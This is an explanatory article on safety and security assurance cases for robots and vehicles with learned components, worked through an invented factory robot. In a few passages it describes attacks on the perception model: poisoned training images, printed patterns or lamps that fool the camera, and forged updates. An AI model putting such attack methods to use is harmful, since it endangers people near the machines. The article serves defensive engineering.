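# Safety and security evidence for robots, vehicles and industrial plant that use AI

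## What has to be shown, and why AI makes it harder

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. High-hazard industries such as nuclear power and rail have long written them. Makers and operators of robots, driverless vehicles and automated plant increasingly have to produce them too, for machines in which software trained on data makes some of the decisions. Such a machine can injure someone because a part fails, the trained software misjudges a scene, or somebody attacks the machine.

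Safety engineers traditionally left attacks to security specialists. In *Security Informed Safety*, an article for the British consultancy Adelard, Netkachova and Bloomfield call a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider the impact of security. A security-informed safety case also argues, with evidence, that attacks will not make the system unsafe.

### An invented robot

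Most of the difficulties show up in one small example. The robot here is invented, and so is every number attached to it.

The robot carries loads between a store and an assembly line at 1.5 metres a second (a brisk walk), along aisles that people also use. A camera feeds a detector trained on images of people, and when the detector reports a person nearby, the robot slows to 0.5 metres a second. A separate laser scanner, which contains no trained software, measures the distance to whatever is ahead and triggers the brakes when anything comes within 1.2 metres. The robot receives new software over the factory network, and a supervisor carries a wireless stop control.

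The 1.2 metres is based on the robot's stopping distance. The calculation assumes that the brakes act after 0.2 seconds and then slow the robot by 1.5 metres a second every second. The stopping distance is speed times delay, plus speed squared over twice the deceleration, which gives 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres. The scanner can therefore stop the robot 15 centimetres short of a person standing still. From the reduced speed the robot needs only about 0.18 metres to stop, so the camera adds a good deal of margin when it works.

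### The terms

Netkachova and Bloomfield distinguish safety, which protects the environment from the system, from security, which protects the system from the environment. A factory robot running over someone's foot is a safety matter. A competitor copying the robot's map of the factory is a security matter, with no injury to anyone. If someone disables the robot's brakes over the network, the security failure becomes a safety failure too.

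A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to physical harm, such as the robot moving at full speed with a person inside its stopping distance. A threat is a way someone could deliberately make the system misbehave, such as by forging a software update that raises the top speed.

The distinction between safety and security matters in practice. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both, and *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*; Zhao, 2026) describes what can go wrong. A driverless car's safety case might claim a mitigation for every identified hazardous scenario. An attacker could defeat that claim by bypassing the signature check on software updates and installing an update that changes a perception threshold. Reviewers who use one word for both safety and security may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough, and never ask for a threat analysis.

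Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly when needed. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* adds that active systems provide it. The scanner's emergency stop is therefore part of functional safety, but a padded bumper is not, because padding is passive.

Operational technology (OT) means hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, give the examples of systems that run a dam, treat wastewater or direct road traffic. The computer that dispatches the robot is also OT.

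A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. In the robot, this is the camera detector. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed an automated system. A driverless shuttle might have an ODD of daylight, dry roads and speeds below 30 kilometres an hour. The robot's ODD is a level, dry, lit indoor floor with adults on foot. Low winter sun through an open loading door could take the robot outside those conditions without anyone noticing.

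### Accident and attack

Netkachova and Bloomfield describe how safety and security have each had their own regulation, standards, culture and engineering. Much of this split follows from the different causes of failure that each profession studies. Safety engineering mostly deals with unintended failures, such as a stuck relay, a corroded wire or a programmer's mistake. Components of the same type wear out at rates that engineers can measure from failure records and use in calculations.

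Suppose the robot's camera misses one person in 1,000 and its scanner fails to trigger a stop one time in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in 100 million encounters, and the designer can cite this low rate in the safety case.

Suppose an intruder reaches the maintenance computer, installs a detector that ignores people, and shortens the scanner's trigger distance from 1.2 metres to 0.6. The robot travels 0.3 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 0.3 metres to slow down, and it reaches the person at about 1.2 metres a second. Both devices have worked as configured. The intrusion is a common cause, a single event that defeats several protections at once, so the one-in-100-million figure no longer applies. The risk now depends on how likely it is that someone who wants to do this gets into the computer.

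Nobody has a good estimate of that chance. Netkachova and Bloomfield counted the December 2015 attack on the Ukrainian power grid, which cut off 80,000 customers, as only the third publicly known targeted intrusion to cause an outage or physical damage. Three events are too few to estimate a rate well. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, argue that safety calculations based on fault probabilities no longer make sense when they have to include attacks, because the probabilities are of a different order. They list a replacement method among the field's open problems.

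Deliberate attack is arguably a greater difficulty than the size of the number. Nobody chooses when a corroding wire fails, but an intruder can wait until the aisle is full, or change tactics after the first attempt fails. A method that works on one robot may also work on every other robot that runs the same software.

The two professions also disagree about how often a system should change. A safety assessor approves a particular configuration, and any change may mean the old evidence no longer applies, so safety engineers prefer to leave a proven system alone. Security engineers expect frequent patches because attackers can exploit known weaknesses that are left unfixed. Five years of running without changes or trouble would therefore increase a safety engineer's confidence in the robot but reduce a security engineer's. Netkachova and Bloomfield warn that security controls weaken as attackers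 and technology improve, which could greatly affect how long installed equipment can stay in service.

Some protective measures improve safety at the expense of security, or the reverse. Nigam and colleagues use the example of an emergency door, which lets people out in a fire but may also let intruders in. Netkachova and Bloomfield found a similar conflict in industrial systems designed to stop on failure, such as those in rail and power plants, because an attacker who only wants disruption can easily cause it. For example, anyone who can trip the robot's scanner at will can halt the line.

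Safety and security measures can also overlap. A cryptographic code that authenticates a message also reveals accidental corruption, so Nigam and colleagues consider a separate error check unnecessary. But they also warn that attackers can target the protective mechanisms. For example, an airbag controller may compare a crash sensor with a gyroscope before firing the airbag, to guard against a single faulty signal, and tampering with the comparison defeats this protection. In 2017, intruders targeted and reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant.

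### What a learned component changes

The scanner's requirement is to brake if anything comes within 1.2 metres, which an engineer can test with a tape measure. A requirement to detect people cannot be defined this precisely, because nobody can list every posture, garment, shadow and half-hidden limb it should cover. The training images stand in for the missing specification, so any case they leave out is also left out of the requirement.

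Vehicle engineers discuss the resulting problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". The standard on this subject covers hazards that arise from an insufficient specification or insufficient performance, although no part is faulty (ISO, 2022). Component failure rates do not measure these hazards.

Errors of this sort also tend to cluster. Suppose the robot's makers test the detector on 100,000 encounters and it misses 100 people, which gives the one in 1,000 used above. People are walking or standing in 99,000 encounters, which produce 50 of the misses, and crouching in the other 1,000, which produce the other 50. The detector therefore misses a walking or standing person about once in 2,000 encounters and a crouching person once in 20. If a maintenance crew starts work in the aisle and crouching people rise from 1% of encounters to 10%, the overall miss rate goes up more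 than fivefold, to about one in 180, even though the robot hasn't changed. Taking several pictures of the same person helps less than it seems to, because whatever caused the miss in one picture is probably still there in the next.

CISA and ASD's ACSC call the general form of this problem model drift. They say that accuracy can fall when a model receives data that its training did not represent, and that changes to a production process can be enough to cause this. Retraining is the obvious remedy, but training on more pictures of crouching people adjusts the whole detector, so the new version may do worse on people it used to recognise. Test results for the old version are therefore weak evidence about the new one. A security patch to conventional software also raises the question of whether earlier test results still apply, but an engineer can usually see which lines changed.

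AI also makes some attacks easier. Someone who slips mislabelled images into the training data can train the detector to overlook a particular jacket. Someone standing in the aisle may be able to mislead the camera with a printed pattern or a bright lamp. This doesn't require breaking into a computer, so passwords and encryption don't prevent it. CISA and ASD's ACSC list manipulation of data and models among the ways to get past functional safety measures. They also note that errors are harder to diagnose and systems harder to audit when a model's decisions are difficult to explain, so investigators may struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

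The agencies' advice depends on the kind of AI. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They are less concerned about small pre-trained models, which some industrial controllers already run for tasks such as spotting anomalies or maintaining a known safe state. The robot's detector is closer to these small models, but its makers still have to show what happens when it is wrong.

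### The standards and the gaps between them

Five standards, or families of standards, come up repeatedly in this work.

| Standard | What it covers | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry | Second, 2010; third expected in early 2027 |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial automation and control systems | A series whose parts have separate dates |
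| ISO 26262 | Functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles | 2018; under review |
| ISO 21448 | Road-vehicle hazards from insufficient specification or performance, without a fault | First, 2022; revision under way |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, from concept to decommissioning | First, 2021; second in preparation |

Several of these standards are about to change. The second edition of IEC 61508, IEC (2010), is still in force, but the 61508 Association expects its successor in early 2027. Voting on the new text, IEC (2026), closes on 13 November 2026, according to its catalogue entry. The British catalogue lists the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, ISO (2018), as current and under review. A new ISO 21448 had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026. *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd Edition*, a presentation by Krzeszewski (2025), a co-convener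 of the responsible working group, outlines the planned successor to the vehicle cybersecurity standard, ISO (2021).

The cause of an accident determines which vehicle standard applies, even when the harm is the same. If a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian because its brake controller has failed, ISO 26262 applies. If the cause is a detector whose training data never included people pushing bicycles, ISO 21448 applies. That standard expressly excludes faults covered by ISO 26262 and cybersecurity threats. If someone tampered with the detector, ISO/SAE 21434 applies. A maker could follow all three standards and still have no argument about how an attack affects the safety claims.

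The new IEC 61508 narrows this gap only a little. Its scope makes security a requirement in the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to IEC 62443 and other documents. An earlier draft, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, called protective measures "essential" in all relevant phases of the system's life once an assessment had found a reasonably foreseeable cybersecurity risk. The scope text in the 2026 catalogue entry does not say this.

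The same draft sorts AI software into technology classes by how far established safety methods can deal with it. It covers class I directly and class II together with extra requirements from another document, but mentions class III only in a note about the hardware that runs it. The class an assessor gave the robot's person detector would therefore determine how far the draft covered it.

### The evidence a case can draw on

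The claim would be roughly that a robot operating in this factory, within its ODD, will not strike a person hard enough to injure them, even if somebody tries to make it do so. Several kinds of evidence are relevant to that claim.

- A written argument, for which engineers have special notations, connects the claim to the records behind it and exposes what it assumes.
- Hazard and threat analysis works out how the robot could come to be moving fast near a person, by accident or by design.
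- Tests and simulation measure how often the camera detector misses people, and in which conditions.
- Analysis of the scanner and of any runtime monitor (software that checks during operation whether the detector is within its assumed limits) can establish whether they still work when the detector does not.
- Attack experiments have skilled people try to fool the camera or take over the controls.
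- Update records identify the software on each robot, who approved it and which tests it passed.
- Studies of human override time how quickly the supervisor notices trouble and whether the wireless stop works when it matters.
- Fleet records and incident investigations cover what has happened in service, including events that no analyst predicted.
- Audits and approvals bring in people who did not build the robot to check the rest.

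## How one argument joins safety and security

A test report on the robot's scanner lists distances, but engineers must also explain why those distances protect people and why the results are still valid after an intruder has had access to the factory network. This explanation is the argument of the safety case. Engineers can write it as prose, but readers easily miss a gap in the reasoning in 200 pages of text. Two graphical notations from the 1990s make gaps easier to see.

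### The notations

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, lays out an argument as a tree. A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim the writers must establish. A parallelogram beneath it holds the strategy, which explains why the smaller goals below are enough to support the larger one. Each branch ends in a circle, called a solution, that refers to a piece of evidence. Other symbols hold context and assumptions, and a small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support. Large arguments span many diagrams, so GSN also has the "away goal", which repeats a goal from another diagram to show that the local argument depends on it.

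Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the consultancy Adelard promotes, has the same elements as GSN under plainer names. A claim is what the writers assert, the evidence is the test results, analyses or records that support it, and the argument is the reason that support is sufficient. Warg and Skoglund (2019), in *Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems*, match GSN's goals, strategies and solutions to the same three concepts in an international standard, so a team loses little by choosing one notation over the other.

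CAE also offers some help with the reasoning. From a study of real safety cases, Netkachova and Bloomfield list five kinds of step that recur:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The robot is safe" becomes "the robot does not strike a person hard enough to injure them".
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as a robot on a test floor for the robot in the factory.
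- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each protective device.
- Calculation derives one quantity from others, as the stopping distance follows from speed, delay and deceleration.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a record that directly supports a claim at the bottom of the tree.

Evidence deserves particular suspicion when it comes from a substitute for the real system or its environment. In 2013 Hugo Teso, a security researcher, demonstrated an attack in which an Android phone took control of an airliner in a flight simulator. Netkachova and Bloomfield object that the simulated use and the modelled environment were unrealistic, and that the attack would not work on certified flight systems. A robot maker who tests only in an empty hall also relies on an unrealistic environment, but this can make the robot seem safer than it is.

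### The robot's argument

A first version of the factory robot's argument could look like this.

- Top claim: on the level, dry, lit floor of this factory, the robot does not strike a person hard enough to injure them, even if somebody tries to make it do so.
  - Detector: the camera detector reports people early enough for the robot to slow to 0.5 metres a second before they are close.
    - Evidence: miss rates by posture, clothing and lighting, from tests with people who do not appear in the training images.
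  - Scanner: the laser scanner stops the robot before it reaches a person in its path.
    - Evidence: stopping distances with a full load and worn brakes, failure records for the scanner, and the trigger distance set on each robot.
  - Network: nobody without authority can command the motors or change the settings of the detector, scanner or brakes.
    - Evidence: a plan of every connection, access logs and the results of attempted intrusions.
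  - Updates: each robot runs the software that the engineers tested.
    - Evidence: signature checks, a list of versions for each robot, and repeat tests after every change.
  - Override: the supervisor can stop the robot with the wireless control if the automatic protections miss something.
    - Evidence: timed trials with supervisors who are busy with their usual work, and tests of radio range and jamming.

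The stopping-distance calculation behind the scanner claim mistakenly assumes that the person is standing still. If someone walks towards the robot at 1 metre a second (an invented figure, like the others), the scanner triggers at 1.2 metres and the two meet about half a second later, with the robot still moving at roughly 1 metre a second. If the detector has already slowed the robot to 0.5 metres a second, the robot stops with almost half a metre to spare.

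So the scanner is enough to protect people who stand still, but the case depends on the detector for people who walk towards the robot. The rate of one double failure in 100 million encounters doesn't apply to them, because they are unprotected if the detector alone misses them. A trigger distance of 2.25 metres would let the scanner cover them too, but the robot would then stop far more often in a busy aisle. The engineers are more likely to find this problem if they have to write down the claim and its assumptions, though they could have found it without a diagram.

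An attack can invalidate a claim without making any of its evidence false. If an intruder shortens the scanner's trigger distance to 0.6 metres, the test reports remain true, but they describe a robot with a different setting. The scanner claim therefore depends on the network claim, and in GSN the engineers would repeat the network claim as an away goal beneath the scanner claim.

Some attacks make several claims fail at once. Someone who steals the maker's signing key can send out an update that passes the signature check. The update claim then fails, and the test results for the detector and scanner no longer describe the software on the robot. The override claim still holds if the wireless stop cuts the motor power through its own circuit, but not if the stop signal passes through the software that the attacker replaced. An attacker could also edit the test logs without touching the robots.

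The tree is still incomplete. Anyone with a spanner can tilt the scanner towards the ceiling, and none of the five subclaims covers that.

### Three ways to combine the disciplines

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud argued for a single security-informed safety case in 2013. The best reason for it is that accidents and attacks often defeat the same claim. In *Security-Informed Safety Case Approach to Analysing MILS Systems*, Netkachova, Müller and colleagues analyse an aircraft gateway, software that controls what passes between applications with different security levels. They argue at three levels, with a policy claim that all such traffic obeys one set of rules, an architecture claim that all of it goes through the gateway, and ten implementation claims about matters such as errors in a configuration file and malicious changes to the program files. A technician's typing mistake and a saboteur's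 edit could both let traffic bypass the gateway, so separate safety and security arguments would repeat much of the same reasoning. Netkachova and Bloomfield add that customers do not want to pay for assurance twice or discover a conflict late in the project.

The gateway example also has a conflict that only a joint argument is likely to settle. When the threat is high, security calls for isolating the most safety-critical applications. When flying conditions are difficult, safety may call for looser rules so that trusted people outside the aircraft can send guidance to the pilots. Netkachova and colleagues find no clear answer when both conditions hold, and suggest that the crew may need a manual override. They also leave to future research a more formal demonstration that the lower claims together establish the top one.

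The main difficulty with a single case is keeping it current. Johnson and Kelly (2018), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, point out that several major security patches can arrive in less time than a joint analysis takes. Joint methods also need safety and security specialists to work together, and security teams are often small. The two professions also disagree about openness, because safety certification needs a transparent argument, which Johnson and Kelly describe as "a clear blueprint of system weaknesses and attack vectors" for a potential attacker.

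Their alternative, the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF), keeps two teams and two arguments, and sets fixed points for the teams to exchange information. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, breaks the technical part into five steps. The teams agree on goals, terms and exchange points, then each models its own process and its own argument. They link related items across the two arguments and update the links when something changes. For example, if the security team found a flaw in the signature check, a link would lead to the update claim, and the safety team would have to decide whether the robots could keep running.

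SSAF's main attraction is that it lets safety and security specialists work at their own pace with their own methods. But a warning from one group reaches the other only if someone has made the relevant link. If nobody had linked the factory's radio network to the wireless stop, a new way to jam the radio would be recorded in the security file but not passed to the safety specialists. Johnson reports a partial evaluation through case studies, which found "some utility" in building models that link the two domains and in identifying organisational gaps. This modest result leaves open whether SSAF prevents accidents or saves effort.

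Warg and Skoglund offer reusable argument templates with blanks to fill in. Each concern, such as safety, security or availability, gets its own module, and further modules cover how the concerns interact. Their example is a satellite positioning unit for a driverless car. One safety goal is that automated driving may be activated only on certified roads. A linked security goal requires protection against false position signals, because a spoofed signal could make the car's software place it on a certified road when it is actually on an ordinary street.

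Patterns are particularly useful for bought-in parts. A supplier can argue for the positioning unit under assumed conditions, and the car maker then has to show that the car meets those conditions. The robot's maker could treat the scanner the same way. However, the arguments grow quickly as concerns are added. Three concerns give three pairs to examine and five give ten, before counting larger combinations. Warg and Skoglund accept that the arguments can become very large and need good software tools. A template also makes it easy to fill in the blanks without much thought, although it is meant to encourage thought.

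The published trials use different examples, including an aircraft gateway, an insulin pump and a positioning unit, so they don't show which method would find the most problems in a given robot. The choice probably depends on the organisation. A firm with six engineers has no separate teams to coordinate, so it may as well write one case. A vehicle maker with dozens of suppliers almost has to divide its case into modules. Warg and Skoglund prefer defined points of contact between the disciplines to a fully merged process, and cite Johnson and Kelly in support, so a large firm could reasonably combine patterns with such points of contact.

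### Arguing for a learned component

The claim about the detector needs its own argument, because nobody can check the detector line by line against a specification. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method from the University of York for building one. AMLAS has six stages, and each ends with a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) pattern for the team to complete. The team may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one produces a poor result.

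Stage 1 determines how much of the system's safety depends on the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues note that a conventional component that provides redundancy may reduce this dependence. In the robot, the scanner covers people who stand still, so the detector is needed mainly for people who walk towards the robot. With the same brakes and walking speed as before, the detector must report a walker from about 3 metres away for the robot to slow to 0.5 metres a second by the time the walker is 1.2 metres away.

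Stage 2 turns this duty into requirements that engineers can measure on a model. They must cover both performance and robustness, meaning performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, Hawkins and colleagues' examples are locating a feature to within 5 pixels, identifying whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and recognising people whatever their pose. For the robot, an accuracy figure per picture would need care, because it doesn't show whether the errors are spread over many people or the detector misses the same crouching person in every picture, which is much worse for that person. Domain experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and observe whether it behaves safely.

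Stage 3 concerns the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the robot, that would mean pictures taken from the height of its camera, in every kind of light found in the factory, with enough of them showing people crouching, and all with correct labels. On labels, Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three eye specialists had settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. The team also divides the data into three sets, for development, internal testing and verification.

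In stage 4 the team trains the model, tests it on the internal data and justifies its choices. In stage 5 the team checks the finished model against the requirements, using the verification data. In stage 6 the team puts the model into the machine and tests the two together. This last test matters particularly for timing, because a detector that finds every person may still take too long on the robot's own computer.

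Following the method takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, reports that the AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of evidence. The method is also narrow in scope, focusing on models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. It assumes that the safety requirements it takes from the wider system are correct.

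In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues say little about attacks and include security requirements only where these affect how safety-critical the model's output is. Planted training pictures would qualify, but a spot check of the labels could easily miss a few dozen of them among a million. The robot's argument therefore needs an extra claim about who could change the training data, and the security team would have to supply the evidence.

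This approach is even harder to apply to newer kinds of AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that traditional safety cases assume a specified system with known ways of failing, whereas developers of generative AI discover many of a model's abilities after training. Evaluators often have no correct answer to compare the system's output with, so they argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. An outside supplier may also change the model without notice.

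Lee and colleagues respond with classifications of claims, arguments and evidence, and with templates for recurring problems such as updates and comparison with a baseline. They apply these to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government, an example with no risk of collision. The robot's detector needs fewer of these classifications and templates than a chatbot does, because it has a fixed task and its answers can be checked. The argument about updates still applies to the robot, particularly if its maker buys the detector from another firm.

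Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produce driving actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) adds two GSN patterns for them. One is for arguing that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but never reach its destination. The same instruction can fall under either pattern depending on the situation. For example, "reverse" is reasonable in an empty car park but dangerous when a child is behind the car.

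Yu and colleagues extend the usual hazard analysis to record the outcomes of safe instructions as well, and apply it to nine driving situations, from changing lanes to reversing. They then build a partial case for SimLingo, a driving model that runs in the CARLA simulator. The case shows how such an argument could be organised, but it provides little evidence of safety on a road. They leave adversarial instructions to future work, so the patterns currently cover careless passengers better than malicious ones.

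### The objection from Nimrod

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a careful safety case would have caught the danger. The people who prepared the actual one assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. They left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

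Critics think the problem goes beyond one badly run project. The writers of a safety case start with the claim that the system is safe and then look for support, so the format may encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this objection in 2011 and argued that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. Security makes the problem worse. Johnson and Kelly warn that a safety specialist working alone to judge the effect of security may be overconfident, because they don't know enough to see what is missing.

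The objection is strong, but one accident cannot show that another format would have worked better. A team that believes its product is safe can complete a checklist just as carelessly.

Bloomfield and John Rushby of SRI International replied in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want a case to record the doubts about it as well as the support, and they call each specific reason for doubt a defeater. The team has to answer each defeater with evidence, change the design or the argument, or accept the doubt openly as a remaining risk. The aim is a case so thoroughly examined that no credible new information would overturn it. For the robot, one defeater would be that a thief with the signing key could make the update claim false. The maker might answer by keeping the key in a device that never releases it and by requiring two people to approve each signature. The file would still contain the objection,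 so a later reader could judge whether the answer was good enough.

Assurance 2.0 also sets a stricter test for evidence, which supports a claim only to the extent that it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a good detector misses one person in 2,000 and a poor one misses one in 200. The good detector has a 90% chance of completing 200 encounters without a miss and the poor one has a 37% chance, so a clean run of that length favours the good detector by only about 2.5 to 1. A clean run of 2,000 encounters would favour it by more than 8,000 to 1. Confirmation bias makes it easy to treat the shorter run as a success, even though the poor detector could easily have produced it.

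Recording doubts can become a formality if writers raise weak objections to their own product and rebut them, which makes the file look more rigorous than it is. Preventing this depends on independent challengers who have access to the design, know about attacks, and receive no bonus tied to the launch date. Yu and colleagues also list several attempts to generate defeaters with language models. This may produce useful suggestions, but somebody still has to decide which ones matter.

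A security case, like a safety case, needs checks on its argument and evidence. In *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, Mohamad (2023) reviewed the published methods for building security cases and found such quality assurance lacking. His own method, CASCADE, starts from the assets that need protection and builds these checks into the case. He evaluated it at a vehicle maker and found that it needed some adaptation for medical products.

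### What firms do with their evidence

All of these methods assume that a firm can find its evidence and knows what it supports. Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations*, asked 12 practitioners at six European companies about this in seven two-hour sessions. Four companies worked in the vehicle industry and two in medicine. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts. Other firms they approached often replied that the subject was on the agenda but that nobody was working on it yet. The six companies are probably ahead of average, which makes the findings more worrying.

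Four of the six companies were still setting up their processes and templates for security work. Teams within the same large company often differed in skill and method. All six companies treated test reports as evidence, and some added training records, staff background checks or incident logs. Developers created most of the evidence, while product owners, risk owners, security officers, auditors and managers each had some part in owning, collecting or overseeing it. At one company, lawyers collected evidence after a claim against the firm, knowing that the opposing side could use it in court.

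Two of the six companies kept their evidence in specialised central tools, and the other four left it with individual projects, teams or systems. Central storage makes evidence easier to reuse, but one interviewee warned that proof of a product's security is "attractive material for attackers", so keeping a complete collection in one place is a risk. Scattered storage reduces this risk but makes it harder to collect or check the evidence for a function that spans several systems, such as the robot's ability to stop.

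The companies had some ways to judge the quality of their evidence, including test coverage and supplier audits, but Mohamad and colleagues noticed that the interviewees had much less to say about how to produce good evidence. Another difficulty is that a vehicle may stay in use for 15 to 20 years, and one interviewee wondered how secure it would be by the end. The companies usually forgot the decommissioning stage.

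The interviews give accounts from a small group and can't establish whether the files matched those accounts. The study covers only security evidence, so it doesn't show how often firms link that evidence to a safety argument. An older study of safety evidence, summarised by Mohamad and colleagues, found that practitioners organised the evidence in text more often than in graphical notations. Many working safety cases therefore probably look nothing like the tree diagrams in the literature.

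The interviewees regarded risk analysis as one of the most important activities. It supplied the basis and assumptions for the argument, and at three of the companies it helped determine what evidence the engineers needed. One vehicle maker found it extremely difficult to analyse all its interconnected services together, so its engineers defined a standard way to build and operate a component, analysed that once, and reused the result for similar components.

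## Hazard and threat analysis

None of the claims in the first version of the argument for the robot dealt with somebody tilting the scanner towards the ceiling. Engineers look for such omissions with a hazard analysis and a threat analysis. One function they can analyse is the scanner's emergency stop, which has a stored trigger distance of 1.2 metres.

### One function, two analyses

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the early 1970s. A team combines an item in the design with one of its parameters and a guide word, then discusses what would follow. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, its flow and the words "too much". For the robot, the team might combine the scanner, its distance reading and "too high". A loose mounting could cause this. The robot would then brake late,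 and the camera detector would be the only remaining protection.

A threat analysis starts with the assets, which are the things an attacker might want to reach. SESAME's *D4.3 Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022), from a European project on teams of robots, finds almost the same six steps in four security standards. Analysts identify the assets, vulnerabilities and threats, then determine the consequences, likelihood and level of risk. One asset in the robot is the stored trigger distance. The vulnerability might be a shared password on the maintenance computer, and the threat might be an intruder who uses that password to shorten the distance.

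Security teams often look for threats with STRIDE, a checklist of six types: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In an automatic braking system, for example, shortening the trigger distance is tampering, and jamming the signal to the brakes is denial of service.

Safety and security engineers who work separately are each likely to stop their analysis too early. Safety engineers may attribute a wrong trigger distance to a typing mistake and add a confirmation box, which would not stop an intruder. Security engineers may record a loss of data integrity without knowing how much it matters. With a trigger distance of 1.1 metres, the robot still stops 5 centimetres short of a person standing still, but at 0.6 metres it hits them. *Security Modelling for Cyber-Physical Systems*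 (2024), a literature review, criticises STRIDE on similar grounds, because the physical effects of an attack go beyond the consequences STRIDE lists.

The current IEC 61508 already requires a hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, as the *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety* from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) points out. But engineers still need a method for considering these actions.

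### Adding attackers to a HAZOP

The smallest change is to add security specialists to the HAZOP team. The team starts from a diagram of the data flows between components, applies guide words to each flow, and records accidental and deliberate causes side by side. Four rows for the emergency stop could look like this.

| Deviation | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Effect | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
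| No distance reading | Broken cable | Cut cable | Robot stops and blocks the aisle | Alarm that identifies the fault |
| Reading too high | Loose mounting | Scanner tilted upwards | Robot brakes late or not at all | Daily check against a post at a known distance |
| Trigger distance too short | Typing mistake | Intruder on the maintenance computer | Robot hits a person while still moving | Lower limit fixed in the scanner's hardware |
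| Brake signal late | Overloaded network | Flood of messages | Longer stopping distance | Separate wire for the brake signal |

The analysis produces the table, usually called a hazard log. Each recommendation the maker adopts becomes a claim in the safety case, supported by a test. The fixed lower limit is especially worthwhile because it protects against both the typing mistake and the intruder.

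Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, applied the method to a golf cart converted into a driverless taxi for private land. One row of their analysis covers a missing camera image, which a hardware failure or tampering with the lens could cause. The cart would then make an emergency stop. They counted needless stops as a hazard because an attacker could choose when the cart stops, and stopping in the middle of a junction is dangerous. They recommended checking the camera feed and image quality.

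They also assumed that the attacker was an expert, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it. The cart was a research prototype, and this was only the preliminary step of a seven-step process that goes on to specific attack scenarios.

The quality of a HAZOP depends on the people who take part. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) adds that the number of combinations can grow rapidly. A robot with 20 data flows and ten guide words gives the team 200 discussions, which take 33 hours at ten minutes each, and the team's attention will fade well before the end. The standard guide words also don't cover the tasks of an automated vehicle, so the team has to invent some, perhaps for a detector that reports a person in the wrong place.

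### Unsafe commands and single failures

System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), which William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed in 2013, works from the top down. It starts with a list of losses the owner wants to prevent and a diagram of who or what controls what. The team identifies the hazardous states that could lead to each loss, then checks whether each command in the diagram could create one by being missing, given when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or ended too soon. For each unsafe case, the team looks for accidental and deliberate causes.

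The worst conditions for a hazard aren't always obvious. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) applies the method to a military drone. If operators lose control of the drone while it is over enemy territory, the worst outcome is that it lands with hardly any damage, because the enemy then gets working equipment and the information on board.

STPA-Sec produces a set of constraints, such as "the robot must not exceed 0.5 metres a second while the detector reports a person nearby". Each constraint can serve directly as a claim in the safety case. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes STPA-Sec as shifting the emphasis from avoiding threats to controlling the system's vulnerabilities.

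This approach is good at finding attacks in which no component fails. Castiglione and Lupu's *Hazard driven threat modelling for cyber physical systems* describes intruders who steal credentials and then misuse legitimate functions. Someone at the factory's dispatch computer could use only valid commands to send every robot down the same aisle at the change of shift.

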